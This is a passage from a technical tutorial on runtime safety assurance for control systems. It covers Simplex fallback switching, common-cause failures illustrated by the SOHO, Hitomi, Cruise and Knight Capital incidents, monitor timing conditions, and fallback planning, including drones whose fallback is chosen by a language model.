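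They tested this by reversing the advanced controller's steering for three seconds. With only the faster baseline controller available, the robot was on average 0.39 meters off its path when the system switched. With both baseline controllers available, the advanced controller could go to 0.44 meters. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 meters from its path in 4,000 simulated runs, including some with other settings. In later tests on the physical robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13, within the 50-millisecond cycle.

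### Adjusting the command instead of switching

Simplex replaces the advanced controller's command entirely. A *safety filter* instead solves an optimization problem in each cycle to find the safe command closest to the one the advanced controller proposed.

With the obstacle 17.0 meters away, the baseline controller brakes at 6.9 meters per second squared. A filter that looked only one cycle ahead would brake at about 4.0, which is enough to keep the car recoverable until the next decision, but it would need full braking immediately afterward. Many filters therefore also limit how quickly the plant may approach the edge of the safe region, so the correction starts earlier and builds up smoothly.

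Researchers disagree about which approach causes more *chatter*, rapid changes in the commands that can wear out moving parts. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with switching and say that filters avoid it. Jäger and colleagues criticize filters because small fluctuations near the edge can turn the correction on and off repeatedly. Either approach can cause chatter. In a test by Maderbacher and colleagues, an advanced controller kept trying to fill a pair of water tanks, and the system switched rapidly back and forth when they were nearly full. Noisy measurements could have a similar effect on a filter. Designers can reduce chatter in a switching system by requiring the plant to move well inside the region before the advanced controller takes over again.

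Filters also need more computation, and their optimization problem may have no solution when limits conflict. Simplex has a simpler task in each cycle but intervenes more abruptly. A filter that uses the same plant model as Simplex is equally vulnerable to errors in that model.

### A wrong controller or a wrong model

Jäger and colleagues' results depended heavily on how well the plant model matched the plant. In the 4,000 simulated runs, the plant followed the equations they had used to compute the recoverable regions, and predicting one cycle ahead was enough. Those equations leave out the physical robot's wheel slip, delays and limited acceleration. With the same one-cycle prediction, the robot's largest deviation from its path ranged from 5.4 to 11.4 meters, depending on the setup.

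Predicting further ahead made the system switch earlier. With predictions of 10 cycles, or half a second, each baseline controller on its own kept deviations within 1 meter, but the combination allowed up to 1.11 meters. With 15 cycles, every setup stayed below 0.69 meters. The researchers chose these longer predictions through testing, so the original proof does not cover the added margin. They suggest including the missing physical effects in the verification instead.

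Mehmood and colleagues state openly that their reachability checks need an accurate model, and consider this reasonable because conventional control theory needs one too.

Simplex can tolerate a wrong model inside the advanced controller because its proof doesn't depend on how that controller computes its commands. But Simplex was built to handle a faulty controller in a correctly modeled plant. An invalidation alarm means that the plant no longer behaves as the model predicts, even though the advanced controller may be working as designed. On the slippery road, the decision module would still calculate 17.9 meters because it would still use a friction coefficient of 0.7. After such an alarm, switching to the baseline controller is safe only if that controller's proof still holds without the rejected model.

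## Checking that the fallback does not rely on the same wrong model

On the slippery road, the baseline controller can behave exactly as its proof requires and still hit the obstacle. The switching rule may let the car get as close as 16.4 meters before braking starts, because that is the stopping distance from 15 meters per second at a friction coefficient of 0.7. With the real coefficient of 0.3, the tires can slow the car at only 2.94 meters per second squared, so it needs 38.2 meters to stop. If braking starts at 16.4 meters, the car hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 2.94 × 16.4), or about 11.3 meters per second (41 kilometers per hour).

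The brakes and sensors worked, and the system switched to the fallback controller as designed, but that controller used the same wrong friction coefficient as the first.

### What the two modes can share

A *common-cause failure* is one fault that disables several supposedly separate safeguards. Even if few failures have a shared cause, they can account for most of the risk that all the safeguards fail together. Suppose the normal mode and the fallback each fail on 1 trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 trip in a million. If 5 percent of each mode's failures come from a shared cause, both fail on about 1 trip in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. Fixing all of the fallback's other faults would hardly change that rate.

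The table lists what a fallback can share with the normal mode, using the car as the example.

| Shared item | How it could defeat the fallback |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Dirt on the lidar, a laser scanner, hides the obstacle from both controllers |
| State estimate | Both controllers use the same wrong speed |
| Physical parameters | Both rely on a friction coefficient of 0.7 |
| Map | The car pulls over onto a shoulder that no longer exists |
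| Software | A bug in a common library crashes both programs |
| Power | One blown fuse shuts down both computers |
| Timing | An overloaded processor delays both the alarm and the braking command |
| Designers' beliefs | The team assumed that pulling over is always safer than stopping in the lane |

Some fallbacks also depend on something outside the machine, such as remote staff and the radio link to them.

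Dividing software into modules does not make them independent. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, call for a separate common-cause analysis of sensors, preprocessing, hardware, data and tools. For example, two separately trained neural networks may have learned from the same dry-road recordings.

### Two spacecraft

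The solar observatory SOHO, a joint mission of ESA and NASA, had a safe mode in which hardwired circuits, rather than the main control computer, fired the thrusters to keep the spacecraft pointed at the Sun. The circuits still needed one gyroscope, gyro A, to measure roll, the rotation around the axis that points at the Sun.

To reduce wear, operators had stopped gyro A after a calibration. An onboard function could restart it whenever safe mode began. But the NASA/ESA investigation board (1998) found that someone had left out the command that enables this function when editing a command sequence.

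On June 24, 1998, a second command error made gyro B, which watched for excessive roll, read 20 times too high. The false reading put SOHO into safe mode. Operators corrected gyro B but did not notice that gyro A was not spinning. When they began the recovery, the computer corrected gyro A's output for a drift that a stopped gyro does not have, and the result looked like a slow roll. After 15 minutes, the thrusters fired to cancel this nonexistent roll. In less than a minute, SOHO was rolling fast enough for gyro B to trigger safe mode again.

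Gyro A now showed no roll and gyro B did. The operators trusted gyro A, wrongly concluded that gyro B had failed, and switched gyro B off. Then they repeated the recovery, which still used gyro A. The roll grew until SOHO lost its orientation, and contact ended about five and a half hours after the first safe mode. According to the board, checking at any time in those hours whether gyro A was spinning would have prevented the loss. Engineers later recovered the spacecraft, but it no longer had a spare roll gyro, according to NASA's *SOHO Re-Certification Board*.

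SOHO had entered safe mode four times before that day and recovered each time. According to NASA's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013), the modified commands were not in use during those recoveries. The team had simulated each modification separately, but never all of them together. The earlier recoveries were therefore weak evidence that SOHO could recover in the configuration it was flying in June.

The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi broke up on March 26, 2016, less than six weeks after launch. Its software tracked orientation by adding up rotation rates from gyroscopes and corrected their error with a star tracker, a camera that recognizes star patterns. That morning, the star tracker stopped providing readings after a turn, while the estimated gyroscope error was temporarily high. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency JAXA, reconstructs what probably happened next.

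The estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour, so the software computed a rotation while the satellite was still. Hitomi's reaction wheels, heavy spinning disks that turn a spacecraft, countered the nonexistent rotation and set the satellite turning. The star tracker later resumed, but its readings differed from the computed orientation by more than 1 degree, and the designers had set the software to reject such readings as noise.

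A Sun sensor could have exposed the error, but the check for a wrong Sun angle did not use it. The sensor's accurate range was 20 degrees and Hitomi's normal pointing range was 30, so the designers feared that using the sensor would trigger safe mode needlessly. They based the check on the computed orientation instead. That orientation was itself wrong, so the check found no problem for about six hours.

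Safe mode began only when the reaction wheels reached their limit. It switched to backup units and looked for the Sun with the Sun sensor, so it no longer depended on the wrong estimate. But it turned the satellite with thrusters, and their settings were wrong too. Operators had uploaded those settings on February 28, after extending a boom that changed how Hitomi's mass was distributed. Someone had entered negative numbers where the software needed positive ones, and nobody had tested the settings in a simulator. The thrusters made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels probably broke off at their bases. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts the satellite's cost at $273 million.

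Hitomi's final fallback was largely independent of the original fault but failed because of a different one. So besides separating a fallback from the normal mode, someone has to test it with the settings it will use.

### A robotaxi and a trading firm

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Until then the taxi had tracked both the pedestrian and the other car correctly, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The taxi braked hard but struck her.

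After a collision, Cruise's software pulled the car over in many cases and kept it in place in others, depending partly on the location of the impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that when one of its cars struck a pedestrian, the software misread the impact as a side collision and ordered a pullover. The car then moved about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour with the pedestrian underneath, according to the engineering investigation described in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

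A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not classify or track her. The software also failed to register that the car was already in the lane next to the curb. The investigators did not consider this mapping error a leading cause, according to CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision*.

Pulling over after a collision is safe only if nobody is under the car. In the Cruise collision, the software that chose to pull over had already misjudged the impact and lost track of the person the car hit. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It changed the software so that its cars would stay put in the same situation.

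Knight Capital, an American trading firm, used a common fallback for software faults, which is to return to the previous version. In the summer of 2012, it updated the system that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and a change in 2005 had disconnected it from the counter that showed when an order was complete.

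According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers. When trading opened on August 1, 2012, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept buying and selling with nothing to make it stop. Starting at 8:01 that morning, 97 automated emails had mentioned Power Peg, but nobody had acted on them.

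Knight's staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the old code, so flagged orders activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. The old code had caused no trouble while orders did not carry the flag, but by August 1 they did, and restoring the old code did not remove the flag from them.

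### Tracing each dependency

A design team can look for such connections before an alarm ever occurs.

1. List everything the alarm would put in doubt. The car's alarm compares predicted and measured deceleration, so a mismatch casts doubt on the friction coefficient, the brakes, the car's assumed mass and the accelerometer.
2. Start from the fallback's last command and work backward. Write down what the command needs, then what each of those inputs needs, until every chain ends at a sensor, a stored number, a power supply or an assumption. Include the decision module and the calculation of the recoverable region. In the car, full braking needs no friction coefficient, but the rule for when to brake does.
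3. Mark every item that appears on both lists. Then add anything else that the two modes share, because a fault there may cause no alarm at all.
4. Suppose each marked item is wrong in the worst plausible direction, and follow the fallback to its end. For the friction coefficient, this gives the crash at 11.3 meters per second. For Cruise's pullover, it would have meant asking what happens if the car has misidentified the collision.
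5. Remove the dependency, check it with independent information, or design for the worst value. Where none of these is possible, write down the remaining assumption and choose another fallback for cases in which it fails.
6. Repeat the exercise on the machine as it is now, after every change. SOHO's design documents would have shown a gyro that restarts by itself. Only the current commands showed that it would not.

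Good records make the second step easier. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that each learned component have a written contract stating the sensor quality, environment and delays under which it should work. When any of these conditions fails, the component should report its output as unknown or degraded instead of passing on a normal-looking value.

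The method can find only dependencies that somebody thinks to write down. It is most likely to miss dependencies on the designers' own beliefs, so people from outside the team should do some of the tracing.

### Different sensors, simpler physics and wider limits

An independent sensor might have saved Hitomi. JAXA outlines a design in which a Sun sensor with a wider view triggers safe mode when the Sun is more than 30 degrees off. At 21.7 degrees per hour, Hitomi would have crossed that limit within about three hours. The satellite would then have switched to its backup computer, reset the wrong estimate and steered with its reaction wheels instead of its thrusters.

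More sensors do not always help. Identical sensors can fail together, as when three airspeed probes ice over at once. If different types of sensor disagree, someone has to decide which to trust, and SOHO's operators chose a stopped gyro over a correct one. An extra sensor may also trigger needless fallbacks, which is why Hitomi's designers left theirs out of the check.

A fallback based on simpler physics depends on fewer numbers that could be wrong. A car with anti-lock brakes, for example, can brake as hard as the road allows without knowing the friction coefficient. But the coefficient still determines when braking must begin, so simplifying the command does not remove the need to estimate it.

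The designers could instead prove the baseline controller safe for a wider range of friction. If they allow for a coefficient as low as 0.2, the stopping distance from 15 meters per second grows from 16.4 to 57.3 meters. A car that must be able to stop within 16.4 meters would then have to slow to 8 meters per second (29 kilometers per hour), even on the many days when the road is dry and it could stop in time from 15 meters per second.

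The wider range can also be too narrow. If the car brakes at the last moment the proof allows, its speed at the obstacle is 15 × √(1 − actual friction ÷ assumed friction). On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, a car designed for 0.2 would hit the obstacle at 10.6 meters per second.

### Baseline controllers that adapt

Another remedy is a baseline controller that adjusts when the plant changes. L1Simplex, which Xiaofeng Wang, Naira Hovakimyan and Lui Sha introduced in 2013, uses L1 adaptive control. The controller predicts how the plant will respond, treats any difference from the measured response as an unknown disturbance, and changes its command to cancel that disturbance. A filter removes rapid changes from this correction, so the disturbance estimate can update quickly without making the commands erratic.

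Suppose the car's brakes deliver only 60 percent of the commanded force on a dry road. The controller commands a deceleration of 4 meters per second squared and measures 2.4. It raises the command to about 6.7, and the car slows at the intended 4. The fixed baseline controller would have kept braking too gently.

This works because the brakes have force to spare. On the slippery road, pressing them harder cannot produce more than 2.94 meters per second squared of deceleration and may lock the wheels. SL1-Simplex, published by Yanbing Mao and colleagues in 2023 for cars in unforeseen environments, therefore also limits wheel slip. When the car leaves its safe operating range or its behavior differs too much from the model, the system learns a new vehicle model from recent data. In later work by Mao, Sha and colleagues on *runtime learning*, a neural network continues to train on the real machine,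 while a physics-based controller takes over near the safety limits and recomputes its own control law for current conditions.

Learning cannot restore distance the car has already used up. Even if the controller had the true coefficient at once, the car would be 16.4 meters from the obstacle and need 38.2 meters to stop. Collecting data for half a second while braking would use another 7 meters. Adaptation helps most when the change shows up early, or when the machine can wait safely while it learns.

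An adaptive controller also depends heavily on its sensors, because it corrects for any difference they report. Hitomi's wrong estimate of its rotation rate came from a similar running correction meant to remove gyroscope error.

Adaptation also changes the controller that engineers verified. Spotorno and colleagues instead propose keeping a library of fixed models, each validated for a stated range of conditions, such as dry or slippery roads. A monitor triggers a fallback when no model in the library fits. The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments. The models could also rely on the same faulty sensors or training data.

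### When the safe channel uses learned perception

A correct friction coefficient does not help a baseline controller that cannot detect the obstacle. If the baseline and advanced controllers get obstacle positions from the same neural network, both will miss the same obstacles. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synergistic Simplex* that *Perception Simplex* gives the safety layer its own detector. The detector applies geometry to lidar measurements and uses no machine learning.

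This detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Distant obstacles therefore have to be taller for detection to be guaranteed. The designers use this limit to derive a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the neural network misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes the car to a halt.

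The guarantee applies only when obstacles are stationary and the sensors and brakes work. A wrong friction coefficient would also undermine the guarantee, because the safe speed depends on stopping distance. Fox Business reports that the pedestrian dropped out of the lidar's view after the Cruise collision. A lidar detector alone might therefore not have kept that car from moving.

Perception Simplex also stops too often, because it has no lane information and may brake for a car parked beside the road. In *Synergistic Simplex*, the safety layer takes lane positions from the neural network. The layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest.

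Bansal and colleagues tested two safety designs, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, in a driving simulator with ten runs per setup. They made the neural network miss a parked obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in every run using the network alone and in none using either safety design. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes, but Perception Simplex finished only 1 of 10 routes because it kept making emergency stops, while Synergistic Simplex finished 7.

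The gain comes with a new dependency, which Bansal and colleagues restrict with a rule. They draw every function as a point and connect two points with an arrow when a fault can pass from one to the other. The safety layer may use an output only if no chain of arrows links that output to the obstacle detector in either direction. This rules out shared preprocessing, for example, because one fault there could make the neural network miss an obstacle and also give the safety layer wrong data. Under this rule, the system stays as safe as Perception Simplex when obstacle detection is the only part that fails.

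When lane detection fails too, neither Perception Simplex nor Synergistic Simplex guarantees safety, and Synergistic Simplex is riskier. Let p be the chance that a lane fault by itself leads to a dangerous command, q the chance that a missed obstacle does, and r the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both faults are present, the chance of a dangerous command is p + q − pq for the neural network alone, p with Perception Simplex, and p + qr(1 − p) with Synergistic Simplex. For p = 0.2, q = 0.5 and r = 0.4, these come to 60, 20 and 36 percent.

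The added risk, which Bansal and colleagues call marginal, depends on r and on how often the two faults coincide. They assumed correct lane detection throughout their experiments, so they measured the benefit of sharing but not this risk.

Their rule also does not exclude faults with a common origin. Lane and obstacle detection may have no arrow between them and still use the same camera, and in these tests both outputs came from one neural network. The October 2026 survey *Towards Safe World Models* identifies this danger in systems where one learned model both predicts the future and chooses or scores actions, because shared representations and data can make the parts fail together. If such a model loses track of a hidden obstacle, it may predict a clear path, and a checker that reads the same internal state will approve that path. The survey therefore treats a model's assessment of a plan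 as good evidence only if the model is sufficiently independent of the system it assesses.

The safety layer can also send information to the planner without weakening its own check. In a second test, it sent the planner the missed obstacle's location and allowed it to replan before imposing a stop. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. The safety layer still checked every new plan with its own detector, so a fault in the planner could not affect the check. The planner only had to respond before the car needed to start braking.

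## Leaving enough room for a late alarm

Even a fallback that uses no part of the wrong model can start too late. On the slippery road, a car 16.4 meters from the obstacle can't stop in time, however well it brakes. It needed to keep a greater distance while everything still seemed normal.

### The timing condition

The fallback must succeed from every state the system could reach between the model becoming wrong and the fallback taking effect. It must also succeed under every deviation from the model that the designers still consider possible. As a formula:

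Reach(x, T, δ) ⊆ R(δ) for every x in N and every δ in D

- **N** is the set of states that normal operation allows, and x is one of them.
- **D** is the set of deviations still assumed possible, and δ is one of them. For the car, D could contain every friction coefficient from 0.3 upward.
- **T** is the longest time between the model becoming wrong and the fallback taking effect. It includes the detection delay and the time needed to act.
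- **Reach(x, T, δ)** is the set of states the system could pass through during that time, starting from x.
- **R(δ)** is the fallback's recoverable region under deviation δ.
- **⊆** means that every state in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

If the condition fails, designers can restrict normal operation, shorten the delay or improve the fallback. They can also assume a smaller set of deviations, but then the guarantee covers less.

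*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned controllers for mobile networks, calls it a common error to treat every safe state as recoverable. The alarm has to come while the system is still far enough inside the recoverable region that it can't leave during the delay.

### From 17.9 to 48.7 meters

Suppose the car takes 0.5 seconds to detect that its model is wrong and another 0.2 seconds to act. At 15 meters per second, it travels 10.5 meters in that time. It then needs 38.2 meters to stop at a friction coefficient of 0.3. The clear distance d ahead must therefore satisfy

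d ≥ vT + v²/(2μg)

where v is the speed, μ is the lowest friction coefficient assumed possible and g is 9.81 meters per second squared. This gives 48.7 meters, while the rule based on the original model required only 17.9.

The car has to keep this distance on dry roads too, because it may not detect that the road has become slippery until it brakes.

| Speed | Detection time | Distance before braking | Stopping distance | Total |
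|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 0.5 s | 10.5 m | 38.2 m | 48.7 m |
| 15 m/s | 0.1 s | 4.5 m | 38.2 m | 42.7 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 7.0 m | 17.0 m | 24.0 m |
| 8.4 m/s | 0.5 s | 5.9 m | 12.0 m | 17.9 m |

Slowing down by a third halves the required distance, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. At 15 meters per second, even instant detection would save only 7.5 meters. Faster detection matters relatively more for slow machines, because at 5 meters per second the delay accounts for 45 percent of the required distance.

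The formula requires the longest possible delay, but developers often report an average or median, such as the average of 67 steps for the robot in the wind. Designers can instead use a delay that, say, 99 percent of detections stay under, but then the guarantee doesn't cover the other 1 percent. If detection took 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5, a car that had kept 48.7 meters clear would hit the obstacle at 9.4 meters per second (34 kilometers per hour).

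### The three ModelPlex monitors

Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex, the method behind the water tank example, derives its monitors from the verified model. The monitors check whether each change from one measurement to the next fits the model. A monitor that only checked whether the water was above the maximum level m would raise the alarm after the tank had overflowed.

They start from a logical statement that at least one run of the model leads from the previous state to the current one. This statement contains loops and differential equations, so a computer can't evaluate it quickly during operation. A theorem prover therefore simplifies it in advance. It reduces the loop to a single pass, replaces the differential equation with its solution and eliminates the remaining unknowns. For the tank, this leaves simple arithmetic:

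- The flow f is between −1 and (m − x)/ε, where x is the previous level and ε is the longest time between controller runs.
- The new level equals x + ft, where t is the time since the previous measurement.
- Neither level is negative, and t is between 0 and ε.

Each simplification is a step in a proof. If the measurements pass these checks, the model allows the change and the original safety proof covers it.

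This is the *model monitor*. The *controller monitor* checks only the commanded flow and replaces an unsafe command with a safe one before it reaches the valves. The *prediction monitor* checks whether a command would keep the tank safe until the next cycle even if the water deviated from the model by a stated amount.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a controller that ran every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller commanded too high a flow, so the controller monitor rejected the command and the system drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an extra inflow of 0.05 per second entered the tank. The controller monitor couldn't detect this because the commands were still correct. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds. Draining then prevented an overflow only because the disturbance was small.

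Real sensors are never exact, so these checks would constantly trigger fallbacks. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include expected errors in the model. Suppose the level reading can be off by u, the clock can run slow by a fraction c, and the actual flow can be up to k times the commanded flow. The highest permitted flow is then (1 − c)(m − x − u)/(kε), where x is now the measured level. For a reading of 0.5, a sensor error of up to 0.05, a clock up to 5 percent slow and an actual flow up to 10 percent above the commanded flow, the limit falls from 0.25 to 0.19.

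### Why the guarantee needs a bound

The model monitor compares measurements taken at separate moments, and the system can become unsafe between them. The prediction monitor covers the time between measurements, but only for deviations up to a known limit.

Suppose the extra inflow is at most δ. After one cycle, the level can be as high as x + (f + δ)ε, so the commanded flow must not exceed (m − x)/ε − δ. With δ = 0.05 and a 2-second cycle, this leaves room for an extra 0.1 in the tank. If the extra inflow is really 0.3, it adds 0.6 per cycle, and the tank can overflow before the next measurement.

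Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only under such a bound, and without one their fail-safe action remains a best effort.

The prediction monitor is also the least tested of the three. Mitsch and Platzer used their newer theorem prover to produce controller monitors for the water tank, a cruise control, a speed-limit controller and a robot in 0.3 to 23.4 seconds each. They built a prediction monitor only for the water tank, using an older prover, and did 31 of the 135 proof steps by hand.

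A bound doesn't always make normal operation slow. Berrueta and colleagues tested their recovery method on a drone flying past an obstacle. The drone's controller had only an outline that was certain to contain the obstacle, not its exact shape. The drone followed its fast plan, then switched once to recovery mode. With a standard safety filter instead, the drone collided, and with a filter that had a backup controller, it took a wide detour.

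### Planning the fallback in advance

A system can also lose its way because its perception fails. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, address this with a form of *model predictive control*, which repeatedly plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and plans again. In their setting, a neural network estimates part of the system's state from camera images, and these estimates may suddenly become wrong. Their method works as follows:

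1. **Choose the measurements to trust.** For a taxiing aircraft, this might be its speed but not its position as estimated from the camera.
2. **Find a recovery set.** A *recovery set* contains states in which the system can stay safe using only the information it still trusts. A drone that has landed in a field, for example, no longer needs to detect obstacles.
3. **Limit the normal perception error.** A generous limit makes normal operation more cautious, while a strict one triggers more fallbacks.
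4. **Make two plans at every time step.** The normal plan pursues the task. The fallback plan uses only trusted measurements and must reach the recovery set despite any disturbance or perception error within the limits. Both plans must begin with the same command.
5. **Carry out the shared command.** If there is no alarm at the next step, make two new plans. If there is an alarm, ignore the camera, follow the rest of the last fallback plan and then stay in the recovery set.

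The normal plan and the fallback plan start with the same command, so the system has already taken the first step of its fallback plan when the alarm arrives. If it finds no new fallback plan, it can always follow the rest of the previous one, as in black-box Simplex. To keep a fallback plan available, the system may have to slow down or take a different route.

The safety proof requires the alarm to come by the first time step at which the perception error exceeds its limit. If it comes later, the system may already have planned from a wrong position.

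To make a timely alarm likely, Sinha and colleagues calibrate it using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a known error rate. They record test runs in which the true state is known and note the monitor's anomaly score when the perception error first exceeds its limit. They then set the alarm threshold so that only a small fraction p of these scores fall below it. If later runs come from the same conditions, the chance of missing a fault is at most p + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of recorded faults. Keeping this bound below 5 percent requires at least 20 recorded faults, and below 1 percent at least 100. The bound holds even if the anomaly score is a poor indicator, but the monitor will then raise many false alarms.

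### Taxiing aircraft and drones

They tested the complete method on a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 meters of the runway's center line. They had trained its neural network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. In about a third of the runs, conditions such as rain, snow, darkness or motion blur gradually degraded the images. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

The researchers used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The rate of missed faults stayed below the calculated bound at every setting. The false-alarm rate was close to zero even with a bound of 5 percent. With a bound of 10 percent, no aircraft left the runway.

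More than 80 percent of the runs with a fallback would have ended in failure without it. In the rest, the fallback was unnecessary. The false-alarm rate excludes most of these unnecessary fallbacks because it counts only fallbacks in runs where the perception error never exceeded its limit.

They also simulated a drone that lost its vision, but gave it a perfect monitor, so these runs illustrate the planning but provide no evidence about alarms. In one run, the drone aborted its landing and flew away, while a drone whose planner assumed reliable vision crashed. In another, the drone had to cross a road where landing was unsafe. It slowed down and kept a landing spot on the near side within reach until it found a safe path to the far side. When a planner looked for a fallback only after the failure, the drone came down on the road.

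### When choosing a fallback takes time

In later work, a language model chooses the fallback, which adds further delay. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP. A fast detector flags anything unusual, and a language model then decides whether a drone should continue or land at one of several alternative sites. Until the model decides, the drone follows commands that keep all of these sites within reach, usually by slowing down.

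In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the site the language model chose. The 2023 method, which doesn't allow for this delay, did so in 23 percent, and a planner that started only after detecting danger did so in 15 percent. These figures don't show whether the language model chose well. In a separate test, GPT-4 was right 90 percent of the time about whether an anomaly required a fallback.

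The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, but on the researchers' drone hardware, querying GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning took 18.9 seconds on average. At its average speed of about 2.5 meters per second, the drone would travel about 47 meters in that time.

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) do the slow work before the alarm. During normal operation, AI models identify possible landing sites and list likely hazards, such as people nearby or high temperatures. After an alarm, a faster model checks the surroundings against this list while a planner finds a path. On data from a walking robot at a construction site, the hazard check reached a balanced accuracy of 90 percent with the best of three language-embedding models and 66 percent with the worst. Among reasoning models queried on the spot, the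 best reached 87 percent.

A third approach needs no limit on the language model's response time. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) studies a robot whose language model can take most of a minute to interpret corridor signs and delivery requests. The method calculates the latest time the robot can start braking without getting too close to a wall or a pedestrian. The robot follows its current plan until then and brakes unless a new plan has passed the same check.

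In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never collided with anything while moving. Continuing until the deadline reduced late arrivals by up to 64 percent compared with stopping as soon as the language model began to reason. But pedestrians walked into the stopped robot in 23 percent of the 63,000 missions in the main set. The simulated pedestrians never gave way, so standing still was not a true recovery set. Real people usually walk around a stopped robot, but a designer who relies on this should list it as an assumption.

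### Where the guarantees can fail

**The deviation may exceed its bound.** If the friction coefficient is 0.2 instead of 0.3, a car that kept 48.7 meters clear still hits the obstacle at 8.7 meters per second (31 kilometers per hour). Bounds estimated from data can also be too narrow. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested a method that corrects a car's perception using learned error limits. Without the correction, 45 of 54 simulated drives ended unsafely. The correction made 33 of them safe. In the other 12, the perception error fell outside the learned limits, so the guarantee did not apply. Wider limits would cover more cases, but *CoCoNav* (2026), a paper on robots in crowds, notes that they can leave a planner with no acceptable plan.

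**The trusted measurements may be wrong.** In the taxiing test, the aircraft's speed reading was correct in all weather, but on a real icy taxiway, a locked wheel could indicate zero speed while the aircraft was still sliding. The method also assumes a known model of how the aircraft moves, so unexpectedly poor braking could make the fallback fail even with perfect measurements. Checking the timing condition requires knowing a safety mechanism's maximum delay and the sensors it depends on. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends that developers report both.

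**The calibration data may not include the failure that occurs.** In the taxiing tests, the calibration and test runs came from the same mix of weather. If real faults differ from the recorded ones, the bound on missed faults grows by the statistical distance between the two distributions, which nobody knows in advance. A distance of 0.2 would raise a 5 percent bound to 25 percent.

Engineers can collect examples of faults without causing accidents. During the taxiing calibration, a monitor with access to the true position triggered the fallback as soon as the perception error became too large. A real aircraft could do the same during trials with an independent, accurate position sensor. This works for faults that engineers can reproduce, such as poor visibility, but not for those they haven't thought of. Ganai and colleagues don't need failure data because they calibrate their hazard thresholds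 only on safe examples. This limits how often the system rejects safe places, but not how many hazards it misses.

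## Acting safely under every model the data still allow

A car that always allows for ice must keep a long following distance even after hard braking has shown that the road has plenty of grip. Designers can avoid some of this caution by preparing several candidate models in advance. After an alarm, the system discards every candidate that the observations contradict. It then takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates, the *surviving models*.

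### The update and the action rule

Suppose the system is in state xₜ and takes action uₜ, which leads to state xₜ₊₁. If Mₜ is the set of surviving models before the step, the set afterward is

Mₜ₊₁ = {m in Mₜ : m allows the change from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ under uₜ}

At each step, the system may choose any action from

Aₜ = {u : u is safe in state xₜ under every m in Mₜ}

An action is safe under a model if, according to that model, the system avoids harm during the step and can still stay safe afterward.

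If the true model is on the original list, correct observations never contradict it, so it stays on the list. Every action the system takes is then safe under the true model, even if nobody finds out which model that is. In any given state, discarding a model can only add permitted actions, because an action has to be safe under every model that remains.

Control engineers have used the update rule for decades under the name *set-membership identification*. They assume a limit on the noise instead of a probability distribution, then compute every parameter value that could have produced the measurements. In 1968, Fred Schweppe applied this idea to estimating a system's state. Roy Smith and John Doyle developed *model invalidation* for control engineering in the early 1990s. It checks whether a single model could have produced the measurements, as an invalidation alarm does when the model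 sets hard limits.

### Wet road, ice or weak brakes

Suppose the car is traveling at 15 meters per second and is 60 meters from an obstacle when its alarm goes off. Its designers prepared three candidate models.

| Candidate | Deceleration under full braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road, friction coefficient 0.5 | 4.9 m/s² | 22.9 m |
| Ice, friction coefficient 0.2 | 2.0 m/s² | 57.3 m |
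| Dry road, brakes at 60 percent | 4.1 m/s² | 27.3 m |

The car must at first plan for a stopping distance of 57.3 meters. Waiting one second before braking would use 15 of its 60 meters. That would be safe on a wet road or with weak brakes, but not on ice, so the car brakes at once.

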